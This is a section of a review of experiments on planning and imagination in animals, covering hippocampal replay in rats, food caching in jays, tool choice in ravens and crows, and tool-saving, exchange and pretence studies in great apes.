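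Value of a replay = gain × need

Gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choice at a place. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a rat has been turning left at junction A, where it values left at 4 and right at 2. It has just found food worth 10 at the end of the right-hand arm. Replaying the right turn would raise that value from 2 to 10 and make the rat switch, for a gain of 10 − 4 = 6. It will be back at the junction in two steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step, and counting only that visit, the need is 0.9², or 0.81. Compare this with two other steps it could replay:

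| Step to replay | Effect on choice | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn at junction A | Switches from an option worth 4 to one worth 10 | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| Left turn at junction A, now worth 7 instead of 4 | None, since the rat already turns left | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| A turn at junction B, which the rat has a 10% chance of reaching in two steps | Switches from an option worth 3 to one worth 13 | 10 | 0.081 | 0.81 |

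The rat should replay the right turn first. The good news about the left turn has no value to the rat because it would not change what the rat does.

This rule explains the direction of replay. When a rat finds unexpected food, the largest gain is at the last step before the food. Once the rat has updated that step, the largest gain is at the step before it, so replay runs backwards from the food. Before a journey, need matters more, and it is greatest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. In recordings by Diba and Buzsáki that Mattar and Daw use as a test, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run and 395 of 464 backward ones came after it. The rule also explains why rats replay the path to a place where they have received a shock and then stay away from it. The replay changes their choice because they learn from it not to take that path.

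On this account, replay can improve a choice that the rat makes much later, so the lack of a link between replay and the next choice in the eight-arm maze is less puzzling. But the theory does not fully fit that experiment. Replaying an arm should bring little gain once a rat has learned that the arm no longer gives a reward, yet the rats kept replaying such arms. Mattar and Daw also admit that their rule is unrealistic as a mechanism, because the brain would have to know what an update would change before running it. They describe which replays would be most useful but leave open how a brain could find them.

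### Moving through a maze by place cells alone

In all these experiments, the sequences might occur without the rat's control, as they presumably do in sleep. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, tested whether rats can produce them to get something they want.

The rats ran on a large ball surrounded by a screen, which showed a virtual arena with a tall marker at the goal. During about 40 minutes of running, a computer learned to decode each rat's position from its place cells. Lai and colleagues then disconnected the ball, so running had no effect. Instead, the computer decoded the rat's hippocampal activity and moved its virtual position to match. The rat could reach the marker only if its hippocampus produced the activity for places nearer the marker.

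Three rats managed this with little training, though a fourth did not. They took an average of 15.1 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran there, and the equipment accounted for a few seconds of the difference. They reached the actual goals much faster than the same paths would have reached randomly placed ones, so they were not just wandering. In 10 of the 161 trials, the rats reached the goal while keeping still throughout.

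In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and used its place cells to move a virtual object to the marker and hold it there. The rats sometimes did this for long stretches, up to 44 seconds, without moving the ball. One of the three rats could not see the object it was controlling. Removing the short bursts of activity associated with replay from the data made no difference to the results, so the rats were doing something much slower than replay, on a timescale closer to that of a person imagining a walk across a room.

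This is the best evidence so far that a rat can control which distant place its hippocampus represents. It falls short of offline simulation in the strict sense, because the rats could see the marker and usually turned towards it, so the activity was still coupled to what they were seeing. Turning alone was not enough, since the activity they needed depended on where the marker stood in the arena. In a related experiment, Coulter and colleagues (2024) removed the marker and rewarded rats for producing the activity that represented a place the experimenters had picked, with no cue to show which one. The rats learned to do it, and their activity often jumped directly to the target, which suggests recalling a place more than simulating a journey to it.

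"Volitional" here means that the rats adjusted the activity to achieve a goal. Lai and colleagues say nobody knows whether rats have this control over ordinary replay, and note that similar sequences arise in sleep without intention.

### Corballis and Suddendorf on rats

In 2007, Michael Corballis and Thomas Suddendorf concluded that mental time travel seemed to be unique to humans. Corballis changed his mind largely because of these recordings, and by 2013 he thought that human mental time travel was continuous with something much older that rats also have. In *Wandering tales*, he points out that the sequences include paths the rat never took, so they are not just records. He also describes rats that learned to alternate left and right turns and ran in a wheel between trials. Hippocampal activity during the runs showed which way they would turn next.

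Suddendorf replied the same year that the recordings did not justify this conclusion. In the theatre metaphor he and Corballis had used, Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences show little more than a stage. They contain places in order, but no sign that the rat represents itself at the home well or represents the journey as a future event.

*The recursive grammar of mental time travel* similarly puts replay at the lowest level of its scheme, alongside the kind of mind-wandering that people notice only afterwards, because a brain can map out a route without any awareness that the route belongs to the past or the future. In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, Comrie and colleagues suggest that time may be the wrong thing to look for. They interpret the alternation at the fork as representing possibilities, which a rat could represent without placing them in time.

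Much of this dispute is about what counts as mental time travel. Corballis's evidence is good if the claim is that people imagine the future using brain mechanisms that rats also have. If mental time travel requires knowing that the imagined event is in one's own future, Suddendorf has the stronger case. Even complete agreement about the mechanisms would not show whether a rat experiences anything when they are active.

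The psychologist Jonathon Crystal took up that question in 2025, using episodic memory in rats to argue for subjective experience. In a study his laboratory published in 2018, rats smelled a list of odours whose length they could not predict, then had to pick out the second-last odour in one setting and the fourth-last in another. A rat can't know in advance which odour will be fourth from the end, so it seems to have to go back through the list in memory.

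This is impressive evidence that rats remember the order of particular events, but it is harder to infer experience from it. If episodic memory includes autonoetic consciousness, as Tulving held, a correct choice of odour does not establish that rats have episodic memory. If the term covers only memory for what happened and in what order, the experiments do show that rats have it, but connecting it with experience requires a separate argument. The usual argument is that when people go back through a list, they experience doing so. That is the fifth step of the inference from planning to consciousness, and the rats' success at the task is not evidence for it.

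### From represented places to experienced ones

The recordings show that a rat's brain represents places other than the rat's current location, including paths it might take and sometimes the one it is about to take. This is much better evidence of offline simulation than behaviour can provide, because researchers can see the sequence of places in the recordings. When a jumping spider picks the right walkway, nobody can tell from its choice whether it simulated the journey first.

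However, a decoder recovers whatever information the experimenter can extract from the cells. The rest of the rat's brain may not extract the same information, and even if it does, the rat may not be aware of it. In Lai's experiment, the computer used the activity on the rat's behalf. Recordings from the hippocampus alone therefore cannot show even access consciousness.

The hippocampus is also unlikely to be where experience itself occurs, since K.C., whose hippocampus was severely damaged, was plainly conscious of the room he was in. If a rat experiences the paths that its place cells represent, this probably depends on how those cells affect other parts of the brain, such as the visual areas. Replay does involve activity in many other regions, but that doesn't show that the rat experiences it, because much of the processing that people never notice also involves many regions.

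One of Kay's findings bears on the reality-monitoring view. The first half of each theta cycle tended to represent the rat's actual position or direction, and the second half a hypothetical one. The brain thus seems to keep the actual and the possible apart simply by representing them at different times in a cycle that lasts an eighth of a second. Fleming and Michel are right that a planner has to keep them apart, but if timing does this, at least in the hippocampus, it does not obviously require experience. The alternation also continues while the rat is running. If the alternation is planning, this is awkward for the idea that planning waits until the brain has settled on a stable percept.

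The slow activity in Lai's experiment is more promising for the rehearsal view than replay is, because it lasts long enough for a person to notice something similar. Researchers could train rats to report it. A rat might learn to press one lever when its hippocampus represented the left side of an arena and another when it represented the right, with nothing on the screen to guide it. If it could then do the same for places it had never been trained on, its brain would have access to what its place cells represent. This evidence would be roughly comparable to that from the monkeys with the face button, and would leave the same question about experience open.

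## Planning experiments with crows, ravens and jays

Crows, ravens and jays belong to one family, the corvids, and many of them live through the winter on food they hid in the autumn. Biologists call this caching, which is unrelated to the cached values of a habitual controller. A jay might hide food by instinct, without planning, so experimenters test whether the birds adjust what they hide, and where, to a future that instinct could not have prepared them for. Corvids and humans last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so if corvids can plan, the ability probably evolved separately in the two lines.

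### Remembering what is hidden, and for how long

In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays bury peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot. The jays went for worms they had buried recently, but chose peanuts once the worms had had time to rot (*Why might animals remember?*, 2024). The delays were 4 hours and 124 hours (*Time in mind*, a 2026 review). A second group never found a rotten worm, because the experimenters replaced the old worms with fresh ones, and still chose worms after the long delay. So the first group had learned that worms rot, and to use this they had to track how long each food had been buried.

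*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a harder version. Jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days they returned to the first two trays and found that the crickets had rotted after three days, though crickets that old had always been fresh before. On the sixth day they searched the third tray more for peanuts than for crickets. They had hidden those crickets before learning how fast crickets could rot, so they must have applied a new fact to an older memory.

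Clayton and Dickinson were right to be cautious in calling this memory "episodic-like". Suddendorf and Corballis point out that people know what happened at their own birth, and where and when, without remembering it. Storing such facts may also require only a simple memory system. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) ran simple memory networks through about 20,000 simulated episodes of hiding three kinds of food at 1,000 sites, to show that the networks could track what was where and how long it had been there.

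### A room without breakfast

Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested whether jays prepare for a particular morning. Over six days, eight jays spent some mornings in a room where they always got breakfast and others in a room where they got no food for two hours. The food was powdered, so they could not hide any. Then, one evening, without warning, the jays received whole food items and could hide them in either room. They hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

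The jays had never hidden anything in these rooms before, so they could not have learned from earlier success where to put the food. *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) describes a second experiment, in which the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and kibble in the other. They preferred to hide each food in the room where they had not been given it.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, which researchers now call compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store each food where they have found little of it. This would spread out their supplies, so that a thief could not take all of any one food, and it would not require the jays to anticipate the next day's breakfast.

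### Hiding food the bird does not want

A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in that food but still wants others. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) used this to test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that animals cannot act for a need they do not currently have. They fed scrub-jays one food before letting them hide food, then fed some of the birds a different food before letting them retrieve what they had hidden. A jay full of peanuts when hiding food might therefore want peanuts when retrieving it. The jays came to hide the food they would want later. Cheke and Clayton (2012) reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, testing the same birds in both conditions.

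These results also bear on the felt-value view. Hungry people seem to judge how much they will enjoy spaghetti tomorrow by how hungry they are now, and a jay that did the same would have hidden the wrong food. If feeling guides the jay's choice, it cannot be only how the jay feels about the food now.

But these jays hid and recovered food several times. On the first recovery, a jay that found the food it now wanted could recall hiding it, and the reward could strengthen its tendency to hide that food again. It would then choose correctly in the second and third sessions without imagining the future. This explanation, the mnemonic association hypothesis, does not explain the breakfast experiment, where the birds had no earlier stores to learn from. Compensatory caching does not explain all the other results, but according to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for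 the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021), the two explanations together cover all the published experiments.

### Where food is usually present but will be missing

To separate planning from compensatory caching, Amodio and colleagues needed a room where a jay had usually found food but should expect none next time. They moved Eurasian jays through three rooms in turn for nine days, while food appeared every other day. A bird that found food on the first day had this experience:

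| Room | Days there | What the bird found | What it should expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 7 | Food, none, food | None, on day 10 |
| Second | 2, 5, 8 | None, food, none | Food, on day 11 |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | Food, none, food | None, on day 12 |

A jay planning for the next day should hide food in the first room, while one evening out its supplies should favour the second room, where food had been scarcest.

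Six jays completed the test, and on the whole they showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. One put 7, 8 and 7 items in the three rooms, and another put 9, 8 and 8. When Amodio and colleagues compared statistical models of the results, the model with an even spread had a probability of 0.72, the one with compensatory caching 0.16 and the one with planning 0.002. In an earlier version with two foods, the rooms also made no difference, but one of the six birds hid nothing and another hid only one item.

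Amodio and colleagues' results are weak evidence against planning. To predict the next breakfast, a jay had to combine a two-day cycle with a three-day cycle after nine 15-minute visits, which many people would fail to do. Raby's jays had two-hour visits and rooms that never changed. Amodio and colleagues also gave each bird only one test trial, and they say their design could have missed all but very large effects. They recommend repeating their own experiments and Raby's.

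### A jay that only learns

Brea and colleagues took a different approach and built simulated jays. Their main model, the Plastic Caching Model, has hunger for different foods, a memory of what it hid where and when, and an adjustable tendency to hide each food in each place. It never simulates the future. Two rules change its tendencies:

- **Hunger in a place.** If the bird is hungry for a food while a hiding place is available, it becomes slowly more inclined to hide that food there.
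- **Success on return.** Finding good food strengthens the tendency that led the bird to hide it, while finding rotten food or nothing weakens it.

The first rule accounts for experiments like the breakfast test, because a jay that has been hungry in a room becomes more inclined to hide food there. The second is a version of mnemonic association. In one experiment with four real birds in each group, jays that had lost their stores from a favourite tray stopped using it, and the simulated jays did too.

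Brea and colleagues compared the model with 28 published experiments, including 11 designed to test planning. When the simulations used as many birds as the original experiments, about half reproduced the most important statistical results. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90% did. A rival model that planned by replaying past events did no better.

Brea and colleagues adjusted each model's settings separately for each experiment, which made it easier for both to fit the data. When they used the same settings for every experiment, the models could not capture how much the experiments differed. Jays may plan, but the published experiments do not show it, because a planning model and a learning model fit equally well.

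### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Ravens did not evolve to trade with people, so testing them on bartering avoids the worry that they are acting on instinct. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught hand-raised ravens to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. The ravens also spent five minutes with other objects that never brought a reward.

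The test resembled Tulving's spoon test. With no box or trading partner available, a raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It then had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in another version, before it could use what it had chosen. A third version added a small treat that the raven could eat at once. The ravens usually chose the useful object, even over the treat, and almost always did so when there was no wait.

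*Flexible Planning in Ravens?* (Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf, 2017) and *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (Hampton, 2019) object that the ravens' training could explain this. The stone and the cap had earned food many times and the other objects never had. A raven might take the cap because caps had become valuable to it, much as a person can pick up a coin in the street without imagining what to spend it on.

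### How learning alone can produce the ravens' choices

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a working model. Lind's simulated raven stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing something with the object in front of it, such as picking up a cap. The other, w, is the value of merely encountering something, such as a person who trades. After each action, the raven updates the first value like this:

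new v = old v + 0.2 × (u + w − old v)

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next (6 for the good food and 0 for a person), and w is its learned value. The same rule, with w in place of v, updates the value of what the raven has just encountered.

Suppose v for picking up the cap starts at 1, as in Lind's simulations, and w for a person starts at 0. (This example leaves out the small negative value that Lind gives each action.) On the first practice trial, the raven picks up the cap and meets the person, who is not food and has no learned value yet, so v for picking up the cap falls to 0.8. The raven then hands over the cap and gets food, which raises w for the person to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2.

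On the second trial, the value of picking up the cap rises from 0.8 to 0.88, because doing so leads to something worth 1.2. On the third trial it reaches 1.14. The value of the food spreads backwards along the chain, first to the person and then to the cap, and the raven never has to represent the chain as a whole. After 35 trials, as many as the real ravens had with caps, picking one up is worth 5.98. After 8 trials, the fewest they had with the stone, picking up the stone is worth 3.15. Five unrewarded encounters with a useless object reduce its value from 1 to 0.33.

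To turn values into choices, the model gives each option a share in proportion to e<sup>v</sup>. If the small treat is worth 2, the simulated raven would choose as follows at the start of testing:

| Object | Value after training | Chosen over three useless objects | Chosen when the treat is also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 3.15 | 85% | 67% |
| Bottle cap | 5.98 | 99% | 97% |

The simulated raven only picks the object with the highest stored value, which makes it appear to prepare for the future and resist temptation. The length of the wait hardly matters because these values are long-term memories.

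In Lind's full simulations of 500 birds, performance dropped when the treat appeared and became nearly perfect when there was no wait, as it did in real ravens. The model did somewhat worse than the ravens with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had so much experience with people and objects. When Lind removed the second kind of value, w, the model failed. Picking up a cap was never followed immediately by food, so the model did not learn to do it and increasingly took the treat. Even if an experiment rules out this simplest kind of learning, without w, the birds may still have learned as the full model did.

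In *Contrary to the gospel, ravens do plan flexibly*, a reply to Redshaw and colleagues, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently sense, in a domain for which evolution has not prepared it. Trading caps fits this definition, but Lind points out that the model fits it too, although it cannot simulate any outcome. Planning as defined in this report requires a world model, so the simulated raven does not plan. Its second value has the same function as the later values in the habitual controller's rule.

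The model shows that learning could have produced the ravens' choices, but not that it did. Learning and planning predict different choices when two objects have both been useful but only one will be useful next time. When Dickerson, Ainge and Seed (2018) gave children this choice, those under five picked at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. Young children may therefore pass an ordinary spoon test by choosing whichever object has been rewarding.

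### Crows choosing between useful tools

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind and registered its design in advance. The team included Clayton, who had argued that jays plan, and Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study.

The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned the experiment's routine using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for one minute and then moved to another compartment. After five minutes it chose one of five objects: a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a piece of apple. Ten minutes later it could return to the tube with its choice. Only four of the nine crows completed all the training.

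In the test, those four crows saw the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. The stick had earned them the most food during the routine, so a crow that followed stored values should have kept choosing it and got every trial wrong. One crow chose the right tool on 9 trials out of 10, two did so on 7 and one on 3. Guessing among the five objects would give an average of 2 correct choices. The best three crows also did better than chance if we assume they had learned to ignore the ball and the apple and were choosing among only three objects.

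This is much better evidence than the raven study, because no fixed ranking of the tools could produce these choices. But the crows had already learned which tool went with which apparatus. A crow that remembered seeing the platform could pick the stone from that association alone, without considering what would happen ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely but do not rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that was planning should then take the apple, but one that was only matching tools to memories should still take the stone. This would resemble devaluing the pellets in the rat experiments, except that it would remove the opportunity to use the tool instead of the reward.

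### Several steps out of sight

New Caledonian crows can also use one tool to get another. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, found that captive birds could use up to three tools in sequence, but noted that many different processes could produce this behaviour. If the tools and food are all in view, a crow can choose each step without planning the whole sequence.

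Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, placed three compartments around a wooden screen so that a crow could see into only one at a time. In the main problem, the crow had to use a stick to get a stone from a tube and then drop the stone onto a platform to release meat. The third compartment held another stick, which was useless. The crow inspected the compartments for a minute and was then given the first stick. Eleven of the 14 crows eventually solved this problem, which required 16 correct trials out of 20. Only four solved the reverse problem, which began with a stone.

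Eight crows then faced both problems mixed with a third, in which they needed to take the stone straight to the meat and ignore the other tools. Four succeeded, after 25 to 69 trials. They could not do this by always using the stone to get a stick, because the right use of the stone depended on where the meat was. In the later tests, the experimenters stopped any crow that carried a tool to a compartment just to look inside, so the birds had to choose from memory.

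Gruber and colleagues conclude that the crows can act as Popperian creatures, using mental trial and error. The experiments show that some crows remember what is behind a screen and use this to guide a sequence of actions, but the birds had many rewarded trials in which to learn what to do in each arrangement. In a final experiment, three crows holding a stick did well almost immediately when they had to choose between a stone in a tube and a stone in a platform, but their training had already paired sticks with tubes. This pairing cannot fully explain their success, because the same kind of pairing should have helped them with the stone version, where they did badly.

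A crow could also solve these problems using facts, such as "the stone is behind the left side", without mentally running through the actions in order. Gruber and colleagues leave open whether the crows represent the whole sequence or only its decision points, and whether they use anything like episodic memory. So the best crow experiments are good evidence for flexible behaviour and fairly good evidence for a world model, but they do not show offline simulation.

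### Crows that report what they see

*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews neural evidence from crows. Researchers trained the birds to report whether they had seen a stimulus, which was sometimes so faint that they detected it only about half the time. The researchers recorded from neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. Certain neurons were active when a crow reported seeing a stimulus, even if none had been shown.

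Like the monkeys' button presses, this is evidence of access, and it may reflect a judgement more than an experience. In a second study, some NCL neurons responded when the crow reported seeing nothing, apparently because it had been trained to give "nothing" as an answer.

These recordings concern a stimulus in front of the bird, whereas a crow choosing a tool must use something it saw minutes earlier. Researchers could combine the two methods by showing the crow a faint sign of which apparatus to expect. On the reality-monitoring view, the crow should choose the right tool only when it reports having seen the sign. This experiment would have the same difficulty as the human ones, because an unseen sign would usually also be a weaker signal.

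### A brain without a layered cortex

People have often doubted that birds are conscious because birds lack the layered neocortex of mammals. Researchers have since used a technique that shows the direction of nerve fibres to find layers and columns in the parts of the bird brain that process sensory information. But the NCL consists of clusters of cells and has no such layers.

The implications depend on where experience arises. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when highly connected hubs broadcast it across the brain. The NCL is one of these hubs in birds, so if the theory is right and birds are conscious, the hubs do not need layers. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that the pattern of connections matters more than layers, and this pattern is similar in birds and mammals.

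Recurrent processing theory instead holds that seeing becomes conscious when signals pass back and forth within the visual areas. In birds, the visual areas are among those that have layers. If this theory is right, conscious birds would not show that consciousness is possible without layers, so *The conscious crow* (2021) warns against ruling out a cortex-like structure as its source. According to a third theory, integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, but nobody has yet made the relevant measurements in birds.

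The lack of a mammalian cortex is therefore a poor reason to deny that crows have experiences. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) points out that even in mammals, smell works without some features typical of neocortex. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* argues that experience requires layers, columns and sensory maps, but it accepts other structures that serve the same functions and finds signs of them in birds. However, such structures do not show that birds have experiences, much less that crows experience their plans.

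## Planning and pretence experiments with great apes

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees prepare to reach visible food and wondered whether they could also prepare for food they could not see. He suggested putting the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and letting the ape into the rooms at different times. Later experiments on ape planning have roughly followed this design, according to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013).

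Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and gorillas and orangutans are not much more distant. When an ape solves a problem the way a person would, it may be using mechanisms that both species inherited from a common ancestor, which is much less likely for a crow.

### Keeping a tool for later

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) worked with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a certain kind of tool to get grapes from an apparatus. On each trial, the apparatus was blocked and eight tools lay nearby, two of them suitable. The ape then had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return to the unblocked apparatus, but it could get the grapes only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

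Six apes had 16 trials each and succeeded in 7 on average. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that one ape succeeded 15 times and another twice. The best orangutan and the best bonobo then had to keep a tool for 14 hours overnight. According to Science News, they brought back a suitable one about half the time, more often than chance would predict. In a third experiment, apes could do the task even when they could not see the apparatus while choosing a tool.

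As with the ravens, training could explain much of this. Daniel Povinelli, who studies chimpanzee cognition, told Science News that the apes had used the right tool before and had no experience with the others. Most of the apes did not bring the right tool back consistently until halfway through the experiment, which he would expect if they were learning to associate it with grapes.

Mulcahy and Call had included a control for association. Apes received grapes for returning with the right tool but had no apparatus to use it on, and they did worse. Suddendorf and Corballis object that the control used four new apes instead of the ones that had succeeded before. Two of the four never brought the tool back, so they had no chance to learn that it earned grapes. The other two did as well as two of the apes in the first experiment. The control is therefore poor evidence against association.

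Mathias and Helena Osvath reported a better control in 2008. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* describes how two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at a Swedish zoo learned to use a hose to drink fruit soup. More than an hour before they could reach the soup, the apes chose one item from a tray, and they tended to take the hose even when they could have had a favourite fruit immediately. In another experiment they chose twice, and once they had a hose, they usually preferred the fruit to a second hose.

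A raven in Lind's model picks whatever has the highest stored value, so it would have taken the second hose too. The apes chose as though they knew that one hose was enough. They could have learned this from experience with hoses, but a fixed value for the hose cannot explain their choice. The apes also picked an unfamiliar object that would work as a straw, though it may have reminded them of the hose.

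Apes can also make tools in advance. Bräuer and Call (2015) gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans limited time at a baited apparatus, which made it useful to have tools ready. The apes prepared tools mainly when they were going to need them. But when the apparatus required eight tools, they made fewer than two per trial beforehand and the rest as they needed them. The apes seem to have really prepared, but one would expect an animal that had imagined the whole task to make more of the tools in advance.

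### Keeping something to trade

In Dufour and Sterck's *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), chimpanzees learned to trade a certain object to a person for food. They then had to collect the object and keep it for an hour until someone was there to trade. All of them failed, although three succeeded in a task like Mulcahy and Call's. Dufour and Sterck concluded that chimpanzees can plan, but only when the benefit depends on their own behaviour and not on a partner's.

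Osvath and Persson instead take the failure as evidence that association is not enough to explain why apes save tools. The chimpanzees had often been rewarded for handing over this object, yet they did not collect it at every opportunity. If association were enough to make an ape save a tool, it should have made them save the object too. This is a fair point, but a chimpanzee that planned would also have saved the object, so neither explanation easily accounts for the failure. Chimpanzees usually hand things over only when a person asks, and perhaps these had learned to respond to the request more than to value the object.

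Osvath and Persson tried again with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. None of the apes had shown a preference for a strip of bent metal, but after 5 to 14 training trials each, they reliably traded it for banana when a keeper asked for it. In one test, a person held out a tray and the ape could take one object. In the other, four objects lay on the floor with nobody present, and the ape could take as many as it liked. Osvath and Persson report that both species could save the strip for a later exchange in both tests.

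This result contradicts the idea that apes cannot plan for a trade, but the sample was very small, and one chimpanzee refused to take part in the tray test. The apes had also received food for the strip, so Osvath and Persson accept that such a design cannot exclude associative learning.

An ape can do all these tasks by choosing the right object and keeping it. Tecwyn and colleagues (2013) tested whether orangutans and bonobos could work out a sequence of moves. Food lay on a paddle inside an upright box, and turning the paddle sent the food down towards other paddles. The apes did badly when they had to set one or two of the other paddles before touching the one with the food. But most managed up to three turns in the right order when they could start with the food and deal with each paddle as they came to it.

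The apes apparently did not work through the possible sequences of moves before making the first one. They may have understood the box but been unable to resist the food, though a person who had planned the moves would at least have known which urge to resist.

### A chimpanzee's stones and an orangutan's calls

Mathias Osvath reported in 2009 that Santino, a male chimpanzee at the same Swedish zoo, collected stones from the moat around his enclosure before visitors arrived, piled them on the side facing the public, and threw them hours later. He was calm when he collected the stones and agitated when he threw them, so he did not seem to be collecting them because of his mood at the time. This makes the case relevant to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, although experimenters cannot satisfy aggression in advance the way they can satisfy thirst.

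Much of the evidence came from zoo staff who had watched Santino for years, and nobody had recorded how the habit began. He could have started by keeping stones left over from one display and found them useful in the next. If throwing stones at people was rewarding, gathering the stones could have become rewarding too.

Later observations address part of this objection. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, describe how Santino began to hide stones under hay and behind other cover close to where visitors stood. He held back his usual display so that he could throw before people moved away. Osvath and Karvonen stress that he was bringing about a new event rather than preparing for a regular one. They suggest that he may have recombined memories in a simulation.

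Only the first few times he used hay are informative, since he could have learned from those successes to use it again. A single invention by a single animal could also have been partly luck. Still, this is the ape case that most resembles the role Suddendorf and Corballis call the "playwright", which is to build a new event out of familiar parts.

The evidence from wild orangutans covers many more occasions. In 2006, Science News quoted the primatologist Carel van Schaik as saying that male orangutans' loud "long calls" often show where they will travel a couple of hours later. In 2013, he and his colleagues reported that the direction in which Sumatran males called predicted their direction of travel for many hours. Calls from around the night nest predicted it better than chance until late the next afternoon. Females use the calls to stay within earshot of a male, so advance notice of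 his travel would be useful to them.

These males evidently keep some information about direction overnight, but remembering a heading is enough to produce the correlation. A male travelling to a distant fruit tree might face it when he calls in the evening and continue towards it in the morning, without imagining the journey or intending to tell others about it. Observers in the forest cannot test this explanation by changing the location of his destination overnight.

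### Preparing for two possibilities

Planning often means preparing for several possible events when only one will happen. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this with a vertical tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter dropped a reward in at the top, and it could come out of either exit at the bottom. The best way to catch it every time was to hold a hand under each exit.

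Redshaw and Suddendorf tested 90 children aged two to four and eight chimpanzees and orangutans. None of the youngest two-year-olds covered both exits the first time, but most four-year-olds did, and performance improved steadily with age. The apes did about as well as the two-year-olds. They usually covered only one exit, and those that covered both on some trials did not keep doing so.

The planner's formula gives the value the apes lost by covering only one exit. If the exits are equally likely and the reward is worth 1, covering one exit is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and covering both is worth 1. An ape that imagined only one outcome and took it as certain would see no reason to use its other hand. However, an ape might also be content to catch half the rewards, since it lost nothing it already had when it missed one.

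In a 2021 experiment by Jan Engelmann and his colleagues, food lay on two platforms that a falling object could tip, and chimpanzees could steady the platforms by hand. They steadied both more often when the object might hit either one than when they could tell which it would hit. In 2023 the same group reported a version in which a human competitor tried to steal food. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when the person might go for either one than when they could be sure which one the person would go for.

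The chimpanzees adjusted their behaviour to how many places were at risk, whereas a chimpanzee that simply grabbed everything within reach would have behaved the same way in both conditions. This is better evidence for planning than the forked-tube experiment provided, and it suggests that the earlier failure was partly due to the task.

But a chimpanzee could protect both platforms without representing their falls as alternatives, where one happening means that the other will not. It might expect trouble at the left platform and also at the right one, just as someone whose roof has two holes puts a bucket under each because both leak. It could even imagine the left platform falling and reach for it, then imagine the right one falling and reach for that. The hippocampus of a rat approaching a fork seems to represent the two arms in turn, which raises the same question of whether the rat represents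 them as alternatives.

Researchers could test the difference by letting the chimpanzee see which way the object had gone just before it landed. A chimpanzee that understood the alternatives should let go of the safe platform and put both hands on the other, while one with two separate expectations should keep holding both. A four-year-old who covers both exits might also fail such a test, so the forked tube is not conclusive evidence about children either.

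### Kanzi's pretend juice

At a pretend tea party, everyone can see that the cups are empty, yet they agree on which one is full in the game. To do this, a child needs what psychologists call a secondary representation, which is an idea of how things might be, kept separate from how they are. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, report the first controlled experiments to find this ability in an ape. According to Scientific American, Bastos based the design on 1980s tests of children.

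Kanzi was 43 and had grown up among people. He had learned to communicate with lexigrams, symbols that stand for objects and actions, and he could point in answer to spoken questions. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) gives the number of trials:

| What Kanzi watched | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person poured real juice into one of two cups | Where's the juice? | Right on 18 of 18 |
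| A person pretended to fill both cups from an empty pitcher, then pretended to empty one | Where's the juice? | Right on 34 of 50 (68%) |
| A person pretended to fill an empty cup next to a cup of real juice | Which one do you want? | Chose the real juice on 14 of 18 (78%) |
| A person pretended to put a grape in each of two jars, then pretended to empty one | Where's the grape? | Right on 31 of 45 (69%) |

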